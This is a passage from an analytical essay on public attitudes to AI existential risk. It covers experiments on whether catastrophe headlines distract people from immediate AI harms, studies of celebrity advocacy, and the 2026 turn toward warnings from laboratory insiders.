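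Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, raising the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5 by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as too uncertain to count as an effect.

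| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
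| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests a distraction effect. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi tested for the effect again in the larger third study and did not find it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

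The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. Stuart Russell seems to worry about both kinds of risk. When he testified for Musk in 2026, he listed dangers including racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs and misinformation, according to Associated Press' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

The experiment's results apply only loosely to 2015. By 2024 participants had read about deepfakes and biased software for years, and a few headlines were unlikely to displace those concerns. In 2015 most people had heard little about AI. A reader whose first article on the subject was about Musk's "demon" remark might have gone on thinking that killer machines were the whole problem, and an experiment on people who already knew about other risks could not detect that effect. Participants also saw headlines once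 and answered straight away, while the coverage of 2014 and 2015 went on for months.

Crawford and Calo worried mainly about what researchers chose to study, which a survey of the public cannot measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Alongside them it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on people who award grants, and doing so would be difficult.

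### Does fame hold attention?

Research on other causes suggests that celebrities are less useful to campaigners than they seem. Trevor Thrall and colleagues studied celebrity advocacy, chiefly for the environment, in *Star Power* (2008), and concluded that famous supporters rarely win a cause lasting attention in the mainstream news. In *Signifying the public* (2015), a study of British charities, Dan Brockington and Spensor Henson concluded that much of the public paid little attention to celebrity advocates, but that politicians and business leaders believed the public did, and so were glad to meet the celebrities.

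Both findings fit what happened with AI fairly well. Most of Monmouth's respondents had heard little, even after famous people had talked about extinction for months, while Musk could apparently get an hour with the president. But charities usually ask politicians for aid or a change to an existing policy. Musk was asking for much more, so good access may have helped him less.

AI also differs from most causes because the industry that worried the campaigners kept producing news. AlphaGo in 2016 and ChatGPT in 2022 each gave reporters a reason to return to the subject without a celebrity. If AI had stalled in 2016, as it had in earlier decades, the warnings would probably have become a curiosity. The celebrities may deserve some credit for reporters already knowing to ask about human survival when those events came.

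### The messengers of 2026

By 2026, the people giving the warnings were mostly insiders. Hinton and Bengio had been warning for three years, and current and former employees of the leading companies had described their fears on camera. In September, researchers at leading laboratories warned that unchecked development could pose an existential risk, and within days the heads of those laboratories had agreed on the need to slow down. *Barack Obama* (Gil, 2026) reported that Obama called the agreement a "good and necessary first step" but insisted that he was no "doomer".

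The cause did not necessarily need experts all along, because AI itself changed more than the messengers did. Brooks and Ng had complained that the celebrities did not build AI, a complaint nobody could make about a laboratory head. But whoever gives it, a warning about a product that people use at work will get a better hearing than one about a machine that nobody knows how to build. When Musk told the court in April that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, the claim sounded much less eccentric than it would have in 2015.

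In 2015 the cause already had an expert messenger in Russell, but governments did not regulate AI on his advice or on Musk's. This suggests that a lack of expertise was not what held the cause back. Expertise has not settled the matter since then either, as Donald Trump rejected tighter guardrails in the same week that Obama welcomed the slowdown.

The insiders have their own credibility problem because, unlike Hawking, they have something to sell. A laboratory head who calls for everyone to slow down may be protecting a lead, and one who calls his product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.
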